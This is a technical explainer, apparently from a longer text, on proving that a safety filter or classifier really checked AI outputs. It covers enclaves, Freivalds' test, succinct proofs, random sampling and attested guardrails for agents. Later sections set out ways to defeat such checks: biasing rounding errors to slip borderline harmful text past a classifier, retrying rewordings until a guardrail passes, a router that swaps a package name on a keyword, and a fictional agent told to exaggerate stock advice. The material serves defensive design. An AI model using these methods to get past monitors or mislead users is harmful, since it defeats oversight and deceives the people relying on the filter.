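Packets can also get lost between the filter and the victim. The victim sees this as a drop after filtering, but a congested or dishonest network further along the path may have caused it. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the victim can't tell where the loss occurred unless all the networks involved cooperate, which they consider unlikely.

The victim can test the networks along the path one at a time. It announces its routes so that incoming traffic avoids one network for a few tens of seconds. If the packet loss stops, the victim can suspect that network and avoid it for longer. If packets keep disappearing whichever route they take, the victim can conclude that the filtering network is dropping them. The test doesn't work if every available path loses packets.

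A dishonest host sees the routes change, so it could mislead the test by dropping packets only while they travel through a certain network, which would make that network seem responsible for the losses. But once the victim avoids that network permanently, the host has to stop dropping packets or shift the blame to another network. If the victim keeps finding new networks to blame, it has good reason to suspect the host.

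Ordinary loss also makes it impractical to raise an alarm over every discrepancy. Goldberg and colleagues use two thresholds, such as 0.5% and 1%. The sender should almost never raise an alarm if an honest path loses less than 0.5% of packets, and should almost always raise one if more than 1% fail to arrive intact. For a million packets, the alarm threshold for the sum of squares is 6,667. A careful host can therefore drop a small share of packets without triggering an alarm. That may not matter for high-volume web traffic, but losing one "block" verdict in 200 is a serious problem for a screening service, so it needs exact sequence numbers.

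### Independent counts and required tags

Detecting a bypass requires something the host does not control. Either someone outside the host counts the items, or the recipient refuses every item without the verifier's tag. VIF relies on counting, partly because its victim can't refuse a flood that has already filled its network links. Counting also reveals dropped packets, which a recipient that only checks tags would not notice.

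*TRUSTSKETCH* (Cheng, Apostolaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for cloud providers that combines the two methods over the very short path between an enclave and the server's network card. The system measures customers' traffic with a sketch inside the enclave. An attacker who has taken over the server can still tamper with packets in ordinary memory along that path, so the system treats the card as a second trusted component. The enclave and the card each compute an authentication code over the sequence of packet headers that pass through it, and they compare the codes at regular intervals.

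No threshold is needed here because packets don't normally get lost or change order between an enclave and its network card. The team limits the card's speed so that it can't overwhelm the enclave.

Cheng and colleagues use a timer to end each interval. If the two sides instead compared codes after a fixed number of packets, an attacker could prevent the comparison by dropping every packet. When the timer runs out, the enclave sends its code along the same path as the packets, as an end marker. This assigns packets still in transit to the right interval, even if the clocks differ slightly. If no marker arrives in time, the card raises an alarm. Traffic in the other direction works the same way with the roles reversed.

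The card also sends out only packets that carry the enclave's tag. The tag is a sequence number, so an attacker could add one to their own packet, but the next comparison of codes would expose the forged packet. The system reduces throughput by 7% and adds 6 microseconds of delay. It checks only headers, which suits traffic statistics, but like VIF it would miss changes to a packet's contents.

Some traffic has to pass through several filters, such as a firewall and then an intrusion scanner. *Don't Yank My Chain* (Liu, Sadok and colleagues, 2021) presents *AuditBox*, which runs such filters in enclaves and uses a routing protocol to prove continuously that traffic follows the required path. In a chain of five steps, it adds 72–80% fewer bytes to each packet than earlier protocols designed for the internet.

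The hosting company can prevent the email bypass with a simple method of the second kind, which is to accept mail only from the filtering service. In the screening service, the client's software can use both methods. It checks whether each request it sent has an answer, and it rejects answers that have no tag.

Checking tags protects users who want the filter to work. A user who wants harmful text can install software that doesn't check them, and an administrator of the host can send that user answers straight from the model. If an independent operator runs the model, an auditor can detect this by comparing the number of answers the model produced with the number of verdicts. If the host runs the model too, outsiders have no independent count of answers, and an unfiltered answer leaves no evidence for them to check.

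### Releasing the item that was checked

A tag is useful only if it belongs to the item the recipient uses. The item could change between the check and the use, a risk programmers call "time of check to time of use."

If the verifier reads a text from the host's memory to hash it, then reads it again to look it up in the blocklist, the host can present a harmful text for the first reading and a harmless one for the second. The verifier then issues a tag that combines the harmful text's hash with the harmless text's "allow". To prevent this, the verifier must copy the text into its own protected memory once and use that copy for both the hash and the lookup. The client must also display exactly the bytes it checked against the tag.

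A text of 2,000 plain characters fits in the verifier's 4 kilobytes of memory. The verifier can process a longer text in pieces if it hashes and checks each piece before overwriting it. It also has to keep the end of each piece until the next arrives, or it would miss a blocked phrase that spans the two. If the host runs the classifier outside the verifier, the evidence for the classifier's score has to refer to the same hash.

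A service that displays answers word by word needs a tag for each part it releases. Each tag should cover the whole answer up to that point, because the host could otherwise rearrange approved parts or leave out a "not".

Links and remote images create a similar gap even when the text is unchanged. The tag protects the address from changes, but whoever controls the content at that address can replace it after the check. The client therefore has to send the content through the filter when the user opens it, or accept only a version whose hash was part of the approved item.

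## Checking a computation without repeating it

The verifier should tag a classifier's verdict only if it has grounds to believe the verdict came from that classifier. The screening service's classifier has a billion parameters, so scoring a text of 500 tokens (word fragments) takes about 500 billion multiplications. A processor core that does 25 billion a second needs 20 seconds, so at 1,000 requests a second the verifier can't repeat the work for every text.

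### Evidence that is easy to check

A certificate is evidence that the host supplies with an answer so that a simple program can confirm the answer. *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (Harder, 2020) uses one to show that the smallest sorting network for 11 inputs has 35 comparisons. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps two items if they are in the wrong order. People had long known of a network with 35 comparisons, and anyone can confirm that it works by trying all 2,048 inputs made of zeros and ones. Showing that no network with 34 comparisons works is much harder.

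Harder's search program ran for almost five hours and computed bounds for about 2.5 billion sets of inputs. Condensing the results into a certificate took almost three more days. The certificate has 12.7 million steps, each deriving a bound from earlier bounds by one of a few fixed rules. A checking program confirmed it in 34 minutes on another machine.

The result stands even if the search program has bugs. Harder used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the checker accepts a certificate only if the bound is true, so the check has no probability of error. The trusted computing base consists of the hardware and operating system, the compiler, Isabelle with its code generator, and the formal statement of the problem. Bugs in the program that reads the certificate file would not invalidate the result either, because any certificate that the checker accepts proves the bound.

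A screening service has less room for error, because a verifier that misreads a text approves a different text from the one the client sent. Harder also points out that only bugs triggered in this one run matter for his result, whereas a hostile host can look for inputs that trigger a bug.

Jackson and colleagues use certificates while a vehicle is moving. Their controller arranges the selected laser readings in rows, and the monitor checks three things:

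- Every point is farther away than the car's stopping distance.
- The points span the lane from side to side and from top to bottom.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are too small for an obstacle above a certain size.

The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. An earlier version of the monitor sorted the points itself. The team then required the controller to send them already sorted, which also removed Python's sorting function from the trusted computing base. They tested the system on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when the road was clear and rejected them when the team made the controller ignore plastic cables that represented fallen branches.

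The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, and a tall, thin pole can fit between the points. The car can also stop on an empty road if a bug keeps the controller from producing a valid certificate. Jackson and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach does not fit a controller that is a single trained network from sensors to steering.

The screening service's classifier is a network of that kind. The obvious certificate for its score is a list of all the intermediate results, and checking it line by line takes as long as computing the score. But most of those results come from matrix multiplication, which can be checked much faster.

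### Freivalds' test

Suppose the host claims that the product of two matrices A and B is C. In a test that Freivalds published in 1977, the verifier chooses a random vector r and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the usual way of computing AB takes 4,096³ multiplications, about 69 billion. The test multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3 × 4,096² multiplications, about 50 million.

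Here is a small case. A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the host returns 51 instead of 50. The verifier picks r = (1, 2):

1. Br = (17, 23)
2. A(Br) = (63, 143)
3. Cr = (63, 145), which does not match

If the verifier had picked r = (1, 0), it would have missed the error, because the zero cancels the second column. The verifier therefore draws r from a large range. Suppose all calculations use remainders after division by a prime p. If C is wrong, some row of C − AB contains a number other than zero. Whatever the rest of r is, exactly one of the p possible values for the matching entry of r makes that row's product with r zero. A correct product therefore always passes, while a wrong one passes with probability at most 1/p, or about 1 in 17 million for p near 2^24. A second test with a new vector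 reduces this to about 1 in 280 trillion.

The host must not know r when it chooses C. If it knew that r was (1, 2), it could return (45, 49) as the second row, since 45 + 2 × 49 is also 143. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a verifier that fixes the bytes of A, B and C before it draws the random vectors. The verifier then uses only those bytes of C, so the host can't swap the matrix after the check.

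The test can save much less time than expected from these counts. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) measured ten repetitions of the test on three hardware platforms. With one vector at a time, the test took 2 to 29 times as long as the multiplication itself for small matrices. For matrices with 16,384 or more rows, it took 3–12% as long, although it needs less than 0.2% as many operations. Graphics processors (GPUs) multiply two large matrices far more efficiently than a matrix and a vector. Combining the ten vectors into one matrix made the test 6 to 7 times faster on an H100, a data-centre GPU.

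### A secret vector for fixed weights

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) applied the test to neural networks. Its enclave sends all matrix multiplications to a GPU in the same server and checks the results. The enclave performs the other steps itself, which make up only about 1.5% of the computation in the image-recognition network VGG16.

For a single input x, a layer with the weight matrix W computes y = xW. Choosing a random vector s and computing Ws takes as many multiplications as xW itself, so the plain test would save nothing. But the weights never change, so the enclave can compute Ws once in advance. For each input, it then compares two sums of products:

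y · s = x · (Ws)

To check that y = xW, the verifier compares y · s with x · (Ws), where s is a secret vector and Ws is computed in advance. For 4,096 inputs and outputs, this takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and s = (1, 2), so that Ws = (5, 11). For x = (1, 1), the correct result is y = (4, 6), and both y · s and x · (Ws) equal 16. A host that knows s can return the wrong result (6, 5) and still pass the check, because 6 + 2 × 5 is also 16.

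The vector s must stay secret for as long as the enclave uses it, not just until the host has answered. Correct answers always pass, so they reveal nothing about s, but the host can use a wrong answer to test a guess about it. Tramèr and Boneh show that n checks with the same secret raise the error probability by a factor of at most n. If the screening service makes 100,000 checks a second with p near 2^24, this bound becomes useless in under three minutes. Two independent secret vectors extend that to about 89 years. The verifier can also draw a new secret after every rejection, which leaves the host one guess per secret.

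Storing s and Ws instead of the weights reduced the memory for VGG16 from 550 to 36 megabytes. The screening service's verifier has only 4 kilobytes, too little to hold even one vector of 4,096 three-byte numbers. A verifier that stores s and Ws therefore needs an ordinary enclave, and the code for all the remaining steps becomes part of the trusted computing base.

Slalom was 6 to 20 times faster than running the whole network in the enclave, or 4 to 11 times faster if it also hid the input from the GPU. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times faster than the enclave. For VGG16, the enclave and the GPU exchanged more than 50 megabytes per image, which is practical only if both are in the same machine. The test relies on exact arithmetic, so Slalom rounded the weights and inputs to whole numbers, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.5%.

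Some later systems for language models keep Slalom's division of labour without its check. *SpliTEE* (2026), for instance, hides inputs from the GPU, as Slalom does, but omits Freivalds' test because it assumes the GPU computes correctly. This design protects the user's privacy but provides no evidence that a verdict was computed correctly.

### When the model writes one token at a time

The screening service's classifier reads a text in one pass, so all 500 tokens go through each layer together. Computing a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes 8.4 billion multiplications. Checking the result with Freivalds' test takes 21 million, or 4 million with a stored vector.

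A language model generates text one token at a time, so each layer multiplies its weights by a single vector at each step. In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) present a check for this case that needs no secret. They object to Slalom's stored vector because repeated queries leak information about it.

Merbaum and colleagues start with a random vector that is zero almost everywhere, since multiplying by zeros takes no work. On its own, this would miss most isolated errors. With 40 non-zero entries out of 4,096, the check misses a single wrong number in the result 99% of the time. They therefore apply an error-correcting code, which turns the result into a longer vector in which any error changes many positions. If an error always changes at least a fifth of the positions, a check of 100 random ones misses it with a probability of at most 0.8^100, about 1 in 5 billion. The code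 and the weights are public, so anyone can encode the weights once, and anyone else can check the encoding.

In Maverick, the client is also the verifier. It checks the server's matrix multiplications and carries out the steps between them itself. Over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, a laptop without a separate GPU generated 7 to 15 tokens a second using Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model that it could not run on its own. The results stayed close to those of the original models because the client returns to ordinary decimal arithmetic after each multiplication. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.2%.

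The method needs public weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that an auditor cannot run Freivalds' test with only a commitment to secret weights, because the auditor has to multiply by the weights themselves. The operator of a safety classifier may not want to publish its weights, since attackers could use them to search for harmful texts that the classifier misses.

### Proofs that are shorter than the computation

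With a succinct proof, the verifier needs only a commitment to the weights. Chiesa and Tromer (2012) explain in *Proof-carrying data* that a false statement may have a proof the verifier would accept, but nobody can find one with a feasible amount of computation, except with a tiny probability such as 2^−100. They described the constructions known at the time as too heavy for practical use.

Many current systems rely on the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value. Suppose the host has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. Their four positions correspond to the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The host extends the list to a function f(x, y) that equals the committed numbers at these pairs and is linear in x and in y, so f is also defined at points between and beyond them.

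1. The host sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), which is 8 + x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 9 = 17.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 10. The host now has to show that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) equals g(10), which is 18.
3. The host sends h(y) = f(10, y), which is 32y − 7. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −7 + 25 = 18.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, and computes h(4) = 121. It then checks against the commitment that f(10, 4) is 121.

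If the host claims a sum of 20, it has to send a different line in step 1, such as 8 + 4x. This line meets the correct one only at x = 0. At x = 10 it gives 48 instead of 18, so the host has to defend another false sum, and the verifier catches the lie in the last step unless one of its random numbers falls where a false line meets the true one. A sum of a million numbers takes 20 rounds instead of two. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, so the protocol covers matrix multiplication. For steps such as rounding, the host proves that every pair of input and output occurs in a fixed table.

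Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a fixed number p, so a host could pass off a wrong value that differs from the right one by a multiple of p. For example, 5 and p + 5 count as equal, although a classifier would treat them very differently. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, therefore adds limits to every equation that keep both sides below p. If p is about 2^31, the margin is small, since a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers already reaches 2^29.

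### What current proofs cost

In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. Its figures in the table come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
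|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens a second | 44 tokens a second (4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds) |
| Compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | 41 to 50 times as long |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
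| Time to check a proof | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |

According to Infobae, Anthropic reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. FlashProve is much faster, but Solberg notes that it reaches its speed by proving 24 texts together. Merbaum and colleagues cite a proving time of 58.8 seconds for a single text of 1,024 tokens.

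By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely one after the given text. This suits a classifier that answers with a single word such as "safe", but it is a serious limitation for a long reply. Sable proves a whole reply, including the random choice of words, which depends on a nonce from the client.

Checking a proof takes about 20 seconds, which is also how long one core needs to run the screening service's small classifier on a text. A proof for such a small model may be quicker to check, but the comparison suggests that succinct proofs are mainly useful when the model is large or its weights are secret. The secrecy is also limited. Solberg estimates that Sable would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and FlashProve needs a new commitment after about 16 million requests.

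Both systems prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, and its outputs sometimes differ from the original's. On a standard collection of texts, the most likely next token in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Solberg reports a mismatch for FlashProve of 6.8% on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. The effect on complete tasks can be smaller. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and a school mathematics test. A service that adopts such a proof still has to run the whole-number version and measure how well that version detects harmful texts.

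The verifying program must also be correct. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol in Lean, another proof assistant, and wrote one verifier in Lean and a faster one in C++. The two gave the same result on every test proof. But Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

### Repeating a random sample

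The verifier can also run the classifier itself on a few randomly chosen texts. If the host has falsified a share f of its verdicts and the verifier repeats k of them, it finds at least one false verdict with a probability of

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of false verdicts | Chance of detection with k = 300 |
|---|---|
| 10% | almost certain |
| 1% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 26% |
| One in a million | 0.03% |

One core takes 100 minutes to check 300 texts. A million requests arrive in about 17 minutes, so six cores are enough to repeat 300 out of every million. This takes little computation and can catch a host that saves money by running a smaller model, because the host saves a worthwhile amount only if it does so often. Sampling hardly helps against an insider who wants to get one particular text past the filter. To catch a single false verdict among a million with 95% probability, the verifier would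 have to repeat 950,000 of them.

Sampling more heavily among texts with borderline scores doesn't help much, because a dishonest host can report a very low score for the text it wants to let through. The extra checks have to depend on something the host doesn't control, such as the client's judgement that a request is risky.

Some systems let an auditor check only a sample of the parts of a single computation. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof for each layer of a model and links the layers by commitments, and *Seal, Then Sample* lets an auditor choose how many parts to check. Partial checking is weak here because one false layer is enough to change a verdict. If a model has 32 layers and the auditor checks eight at random, a host that falsifies one layer goes undetected three times out of four. NanoZK's selection method favours the layers where a disturbance most affects the result.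 That makes sense for accidental errors, but a host that can predict which layers will be checked will falsify a different one.

Sampling also makes compute-heavy proofs practical. At 1,000 requests a second with 500 tokens each, the screening service processes 500,000 tokens a second. If Sable's proving time shrinks in proportion to model size, proving every verdict would take about 350 GPUs, while proving one verdict in a thousand would take less than one GPU.

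### Why the host has to commit first

If the host knew in advance which 300 texts the verifier would repeat, it could run the proper classifier on those and a cheap one on the rest. Even if it learned the selection afterwards, it could still go back and correct those 300 verdicts. The procedure therefore needs a fixed order:

1. The host builds a hash tree over all the verdicts in the batch, together with the hashes of their texts, and sends the root to the verifier.
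2. The verifier draws 300 random positions.
3. The host sends the records at those positions with their paths to the root.
4. The verifier repeats the computation and compares the results.

The host could derive the positions from a hash of the root instead of waiting for the verifier to choose them. This saves a round of messages, but it lets the host change one irrelevant record and compute a new root repeatedly until the sample contains no false verdict. If 1% of the verdicts are false, a sample of 300 misses all of them about once in 20 attempts. Reducing the host's chance of success to 2^−100 per attempt would require a sample of about 6,900 positions.

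Succinct proofs have the same problem, because their provers usually derive the verifier's random choices from a hash. Sable increases the computation needed for each attempt by requiring the prover to solve a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes before it learns which positions the verifier will open. Solberg puts the soundness error at 2^−103, including the puzzle.

A verifier inside an enclave can keep its random choices secret. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses this arrangement for training models. An enclave holds the random numbers and the model's state, an untrusted GPU does the heavy computation, and the enclave repeats parts of that computation to check the results.

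A verifier with enough computing resources can repeat the whole computation. *Enclave-Accelerated Replay* (Awad and Karp, 2022) describes earlier systems in which a small trusted program records all requests and responses, and a trusted machine later reruns the whole application from that record. One of them, Orochi, processes similar requests together, which makes it 5 to 10 times faster than a plain rerun for web applications. Its designers suggested copying the record to the trusted machine once a day, so a false answer could go unnoticed until the next day.

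Awad and Karp propose running the most computationally demanding functions in an enclave and recording their inputs and outputs, so that the trusted machine does not have to repeat the computation. Nearly all of the screening service's computation is in the classifier, so their proposal would mean running the classifier in an enclave.

### Rounding errors and borderline verdicts

Repeating a computation works as a check only if two honest machines get the same result. Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and rounding makes the result depend on the order of the steps. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two ones first and then adding their sum to 256 gives 258.

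The order depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests the machine processes at once. Solberg points out that changing one token alters every later token, so two honest runs can produce different replies. A verifier that demands identical results would reject honest hosts.

One solution is to use whole numbers throughout, as Sable does, and the other is to accept small differences. According to Solberg, TOPLOC hashes features of the model's intermediate values so that a verifier with a copy of the model can check them approximately and statistically. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) adapts Freivalds' test to floating-point numbers. Its enclave draws the random vector from a normal distribution and accepts a result if the two sides differ by less than a tolerance, which its designers set by observing honest GPUs.

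*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) takes a similar approach to proofs for models that run in their usual number formats. In tests with five models, it falsely rejected none of about 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplications. The true rate could still be as high as 1.6 per million blocks, the 95% upper bound for a sample of that size with no false rejections. If a verdict involves 1,000 blocks, up to 0.16% of honest verdicts could be rejected, or one or two a second in the screening service.

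Tests on honest machines do not show what a dishonest host can do within the tolerance. Suppose the classifier's last layer multiplies each of 4,096 intermediate values by 0.02 or −0.02 and adds the results. The classifier blocks text if the total is 0 or more, which corresponds to a probability of at least 50% that the text is harmful. The tolerance allows each intermediate value to be off by about 0.01.

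| | Honest rounding errors | Errors chosen by the host |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Random, so most of them cancel | Each error lowers the total |
| Typical change in the total | 0.02 × 0.01 × 64 = 0.013 | 0.02 × 0.01 × 4,096 = 0.82 |
| Score of a text that is really at 69% | 69% | 50% |

The host can therefore get a text with a true score of just under 69% past the filter. A random test like the floating-point version of Freivalds' does not reveal this, because it measures only the overall size of the errors, which is the same in both columns. (The factor 64 is the square root of 4,096, by which random errors grow.)

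The service can account for this by leaving a margin. In the example, it would accept an "allow" only if the reported score is below 31%, since the true score is then below 50%. Texts with a reported score between 31% and 50% would go to a slower, exact check. If the service blocked them instead, a dishonest host could get texts blocked with true scores as low as 16%.

The example includes only errors in the last layer. Errors in earlier layers can grow as they pass through the rest of the network, so the margin for a real classifier could be wider. To find that margin, the designers would have to search for the errors that change the score most while staying within the tolerance. With whole numbers, this search is unnecessary because every text has exactly one correct score.

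## Attesting that a safety filter ran on a model's output

A safety filter, which developers of AI services call a guardrail, is a set of rules or a classifier that checks a system's inputs, outputs or tool calls. If the filter runs inside an enclave, an attestation shows which code produced the verdict, so the client doesn't need a proof of the classifier's arithmetic.

Users of AI agents (programs in which a language model plans steps and calls tools) usually have only the developer's word that a guardrail is running. Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It* illustrates this with a fictional product, ALICE Finance Copilot, which advertises fact-checked, neutral answers. Its developer has switched off the fact checker and told the model to praise ALICE stock, exaggerating if necessary. A user who asks about the stock can't detect either change, and the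 developer won't publish the agent's instructions because they are a trade secret.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can keep an agent private and prove only that the guardrail ran. The developer controls the host, and the user is the client. The verifier is a public program in an enclave, called the wrapper, which contains the guardrail and runs the private agent behind it.

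### From the loaded program to the signed response

A response and its proof come about in five steps:

1. The developer loads the wrapper into an enclave, and the hardware computes a hash of it, the measurement.
2. The developer adds the private agent. The measurement is already complete, so it reveals nothing about the agent.
3. A question arrives. The wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail to the question, the tool calls and the response.
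4. The wrapper computes Hash(question, response) and asks the hardware for an attestation that includes this hash.
5. The client receives the response and the attestation.

The system runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside an Amazon Nitro Enclave. OpenClaw can reach language models only through a local relay, which applies the guardrail to everything that passes through it. OpenClaw doesn't display answers word by word, which makes the guardrail easier to apply.

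The client then makes three comparisons:

| Part of the attestation | What the client compares it with |
|---|---|
| Signature and certificates | Amazon's published root certificate |
| Measurement of the wrapper | The measurement that the public source code should produce |
| Hash of question and response | The client's own hash of the two texts |

The client can get the expected value for the second comparison by rebuilding the wrapper from its source code or by copying the value from the developer. A client that copies the value learns only that the enclave runs the program the developer published, and somebody still has to read the code to check what that program does.

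The procedure has no client nonce, and none of its three comparisons uses the attestation's timestamp, so a host could answer a repeated question with last month's signed response. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar enclave for scoring research proposals, where the attestation includes a nonce to prevent such replays.

Jin and colleagues also run a demonstration bot on Telegram, which gives weaker evidence because its attestation covers only the response. If a user asks whether they can take vitamin C with paracetamol and the bot signs "Yes, you can take both," the host can show the same signed sentence to someone who asks about two medicines that interact dangerously. The bot also decides when to create an attestation, although the user can request one.

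The paper's sample conversation shows why clients need software for these comparisons. The bot states that it has attested the exact response above, but that response begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000" and the attested text begins "No. Do not put the whole". The difference may only be an editing slip, but a client that hashed the displayed text would have to reject the attestation.

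### Tampering, delay and price

The team simulated three attacks. The checks detected a changed line of guardrail code in all 10 attempts, a changed byte in the attestation in all 100, and a changed response in all 100. These results confirm that the software compares the values correctly. They are little evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker, because any change to hashed or signed data is bound to cause a mismatch.

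The timing tests used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, classified texts from ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between users and AI systems. Loki, a fact-checking program that searches the web, evaluated answers to factual questions.

| Task | With the enclave | Without | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Response to a ToxicChat text | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
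| Loki fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Response to a factual question | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34%, which matches the mean of the two ToxicChat rows. The mean of all four rows is 30%. Individual times varied widely, so neither figure is precise. Creating an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds.

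The machine with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw. Most of the difference comes from memory, because the enclave has to hold a Linux kernel and all the software the agent needs. Running the enclave machine for a month costs about $140 instead of $8, which a company can easily afford but a hobbyist may not be able to.

For the screening service, the 98 milliseconds would be a bigger problem. An enclave that creates attestations one at a time can produce about ten a second, so 1,000 requests a second would need about 100 enclaves. The service can avoid this by attesting a key instead of each verdict. The enclave creates the key, the hardware signs a statement that includes it, and the enclave then uses the key to tag each verdict in microseconds.

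### When the classifier runs somewhere else

In these tests, the agent's language model and the safety classifier both ran outside the enclave. The wrapper called GPT-5.1 over the internet for answers and Llama Guard for verdicts, the latter through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to model providers. The attestation therefore shows that the wrapper requested a verdict and handled the reply as its code prescribes. It would still be valid if the provider ran a cheaper model under the same name or returned "safe" every time. Jin and colleagues reply that the public code shows which services the wrapper calls, and that clients can decide whether to trust them.

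One partial remedy is to make sure the request reaches the right company. The wrapper's measured code should contain the server's address, since a developer who could set it later might substitute their own server. The wrapper also has to check the server's certificate, because its traffic passes through the host. An ordinary check accepts any certificate for that address from a recognised authority, including a false one from a compromised authority. Pinning prevents this by accepting only one particular key.

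Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, considered pinning for their system but left it for later. Providers routinely change their keys, and after each change the pinned system would stop working until its operator rebuilt the program and published a new measurement.

Their main concern is the router, an intermediary like OpenRouter that decrypts each request and encrypts it again for the provider. Its operator can read and change everything that passes through. For example, the operator could replace a package name in an installation command with a malicious lookalike, but only when a certain keyword occurs, so that test requests without the keyword don't expose the attack. A router between a wrapper and its classifier could likewise change the classifier's output from "unsafe" to "safe" for one chosen text.

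AEGIS, a router by Xie and colleagues, moves the part that handles text into an enclave and leaves accounts and billing on the host. The host can choose a destination only by name, from a list in the measured code. The enclave forwards requests and responses unchanged, so its trusted path has only 851 lines. To test whether others could realistically audit a program this small, the team planted ten violations of its security rules and had two AI coding agents look for them. One agent found eight, and the other found all ten.

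In AEGIS, the client's software checks the attestation before sending anything and ties the attestation to the encrypted connection. Proof-of-guardrail's clients check afterwards, which is early enough for an answer that a person reads but too late for a password the client has already sent or a command its software has already run. AEGIS's early check adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request and 12 milliseconds when a session starts.

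AEGIS contains no filter and assumes that the provider and the model are honest. If it were placed between the wrapper and Llama Guard, the client would no longer have to trust the router's operator, but would still have to trust the company that runs Llama Guard.

Removing that company requires moving the classifier into an enclave as well. A forum post, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, proposes running an open-source language model in an enclave. An AI company could use the model for safety monitoring, with verifiable limits on what the monitoring may look for, and an outside auditor could use it to check the company's internal practices repeatedly. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built *KNOX*, a test environment for regulators in which the agent and the model that judges it both run in enclaves, using Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 GPU. For each task, KNOX prepares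 a list of expected tool calls, permitted system calls and applicable regulations. A monitor compares every action with the list and blocks any that don't fit. The team reports that the attestations add less than 1% overhead.

### Searching for a response that passes

A guardrail that has to be public is also available to anyone who wants to get around it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious developer can jailbreak it by finding wording that it wrongly accepts. Their example is a financial news agent that gives users false advice along with valid proofs that the guardrail ran.

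A developer may not even need a clever jailbreak, because retrying can be enough. The agent produces a harmful answer, the guardrail blocks it, and the agent rewords it until a version passes. The client receives only that version, with a perfectly genuine attestation. If the guardrail catches a share c of harmful texts and each new wording is an independent try, at least one of n versions passes with a probability of

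1 − c^n

| Share of harmful texts caught | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 46% | 99.8% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost certain |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The 54% in the first row is Llama Guard's result for unsafe texts in Jin and colleagues' test. Real attempts are not independent. A classifier that detects a topic may block every wording of it, but a developer can also learn from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the table shows.

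The wrapper could log its attempts. KNOX records every action and every "allow" or "block" in a hash chain, each with a sequence number. With a similar log, a client would see that 299 refusals came before the "allow" it received. A stricter wrapper would accept each client nonce only once and return the first verdict, whatever it was.

The host can evade both rules by starting a second copy of the enclave and submitting the question there. The client can prevent this by encrypting the question for one particular enclave, as AEGIS's clients do, so the host has nothing to resubmit. This doesn't work in Jin and colleagues' setting, because the agent answers through the developer's account on a chat service, so the developer sees every question.

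Even a complete log does not record attempts made outside the enclave. The developer of ALICE Finance Copilot can expect users to ask, "Should I invest in ALICE stock?" The developer can test thousands of answers against a copy of the public guardrail on an ordinary computer, then instruct the private agent to give the one that passed, so that the log shows only one attempt.

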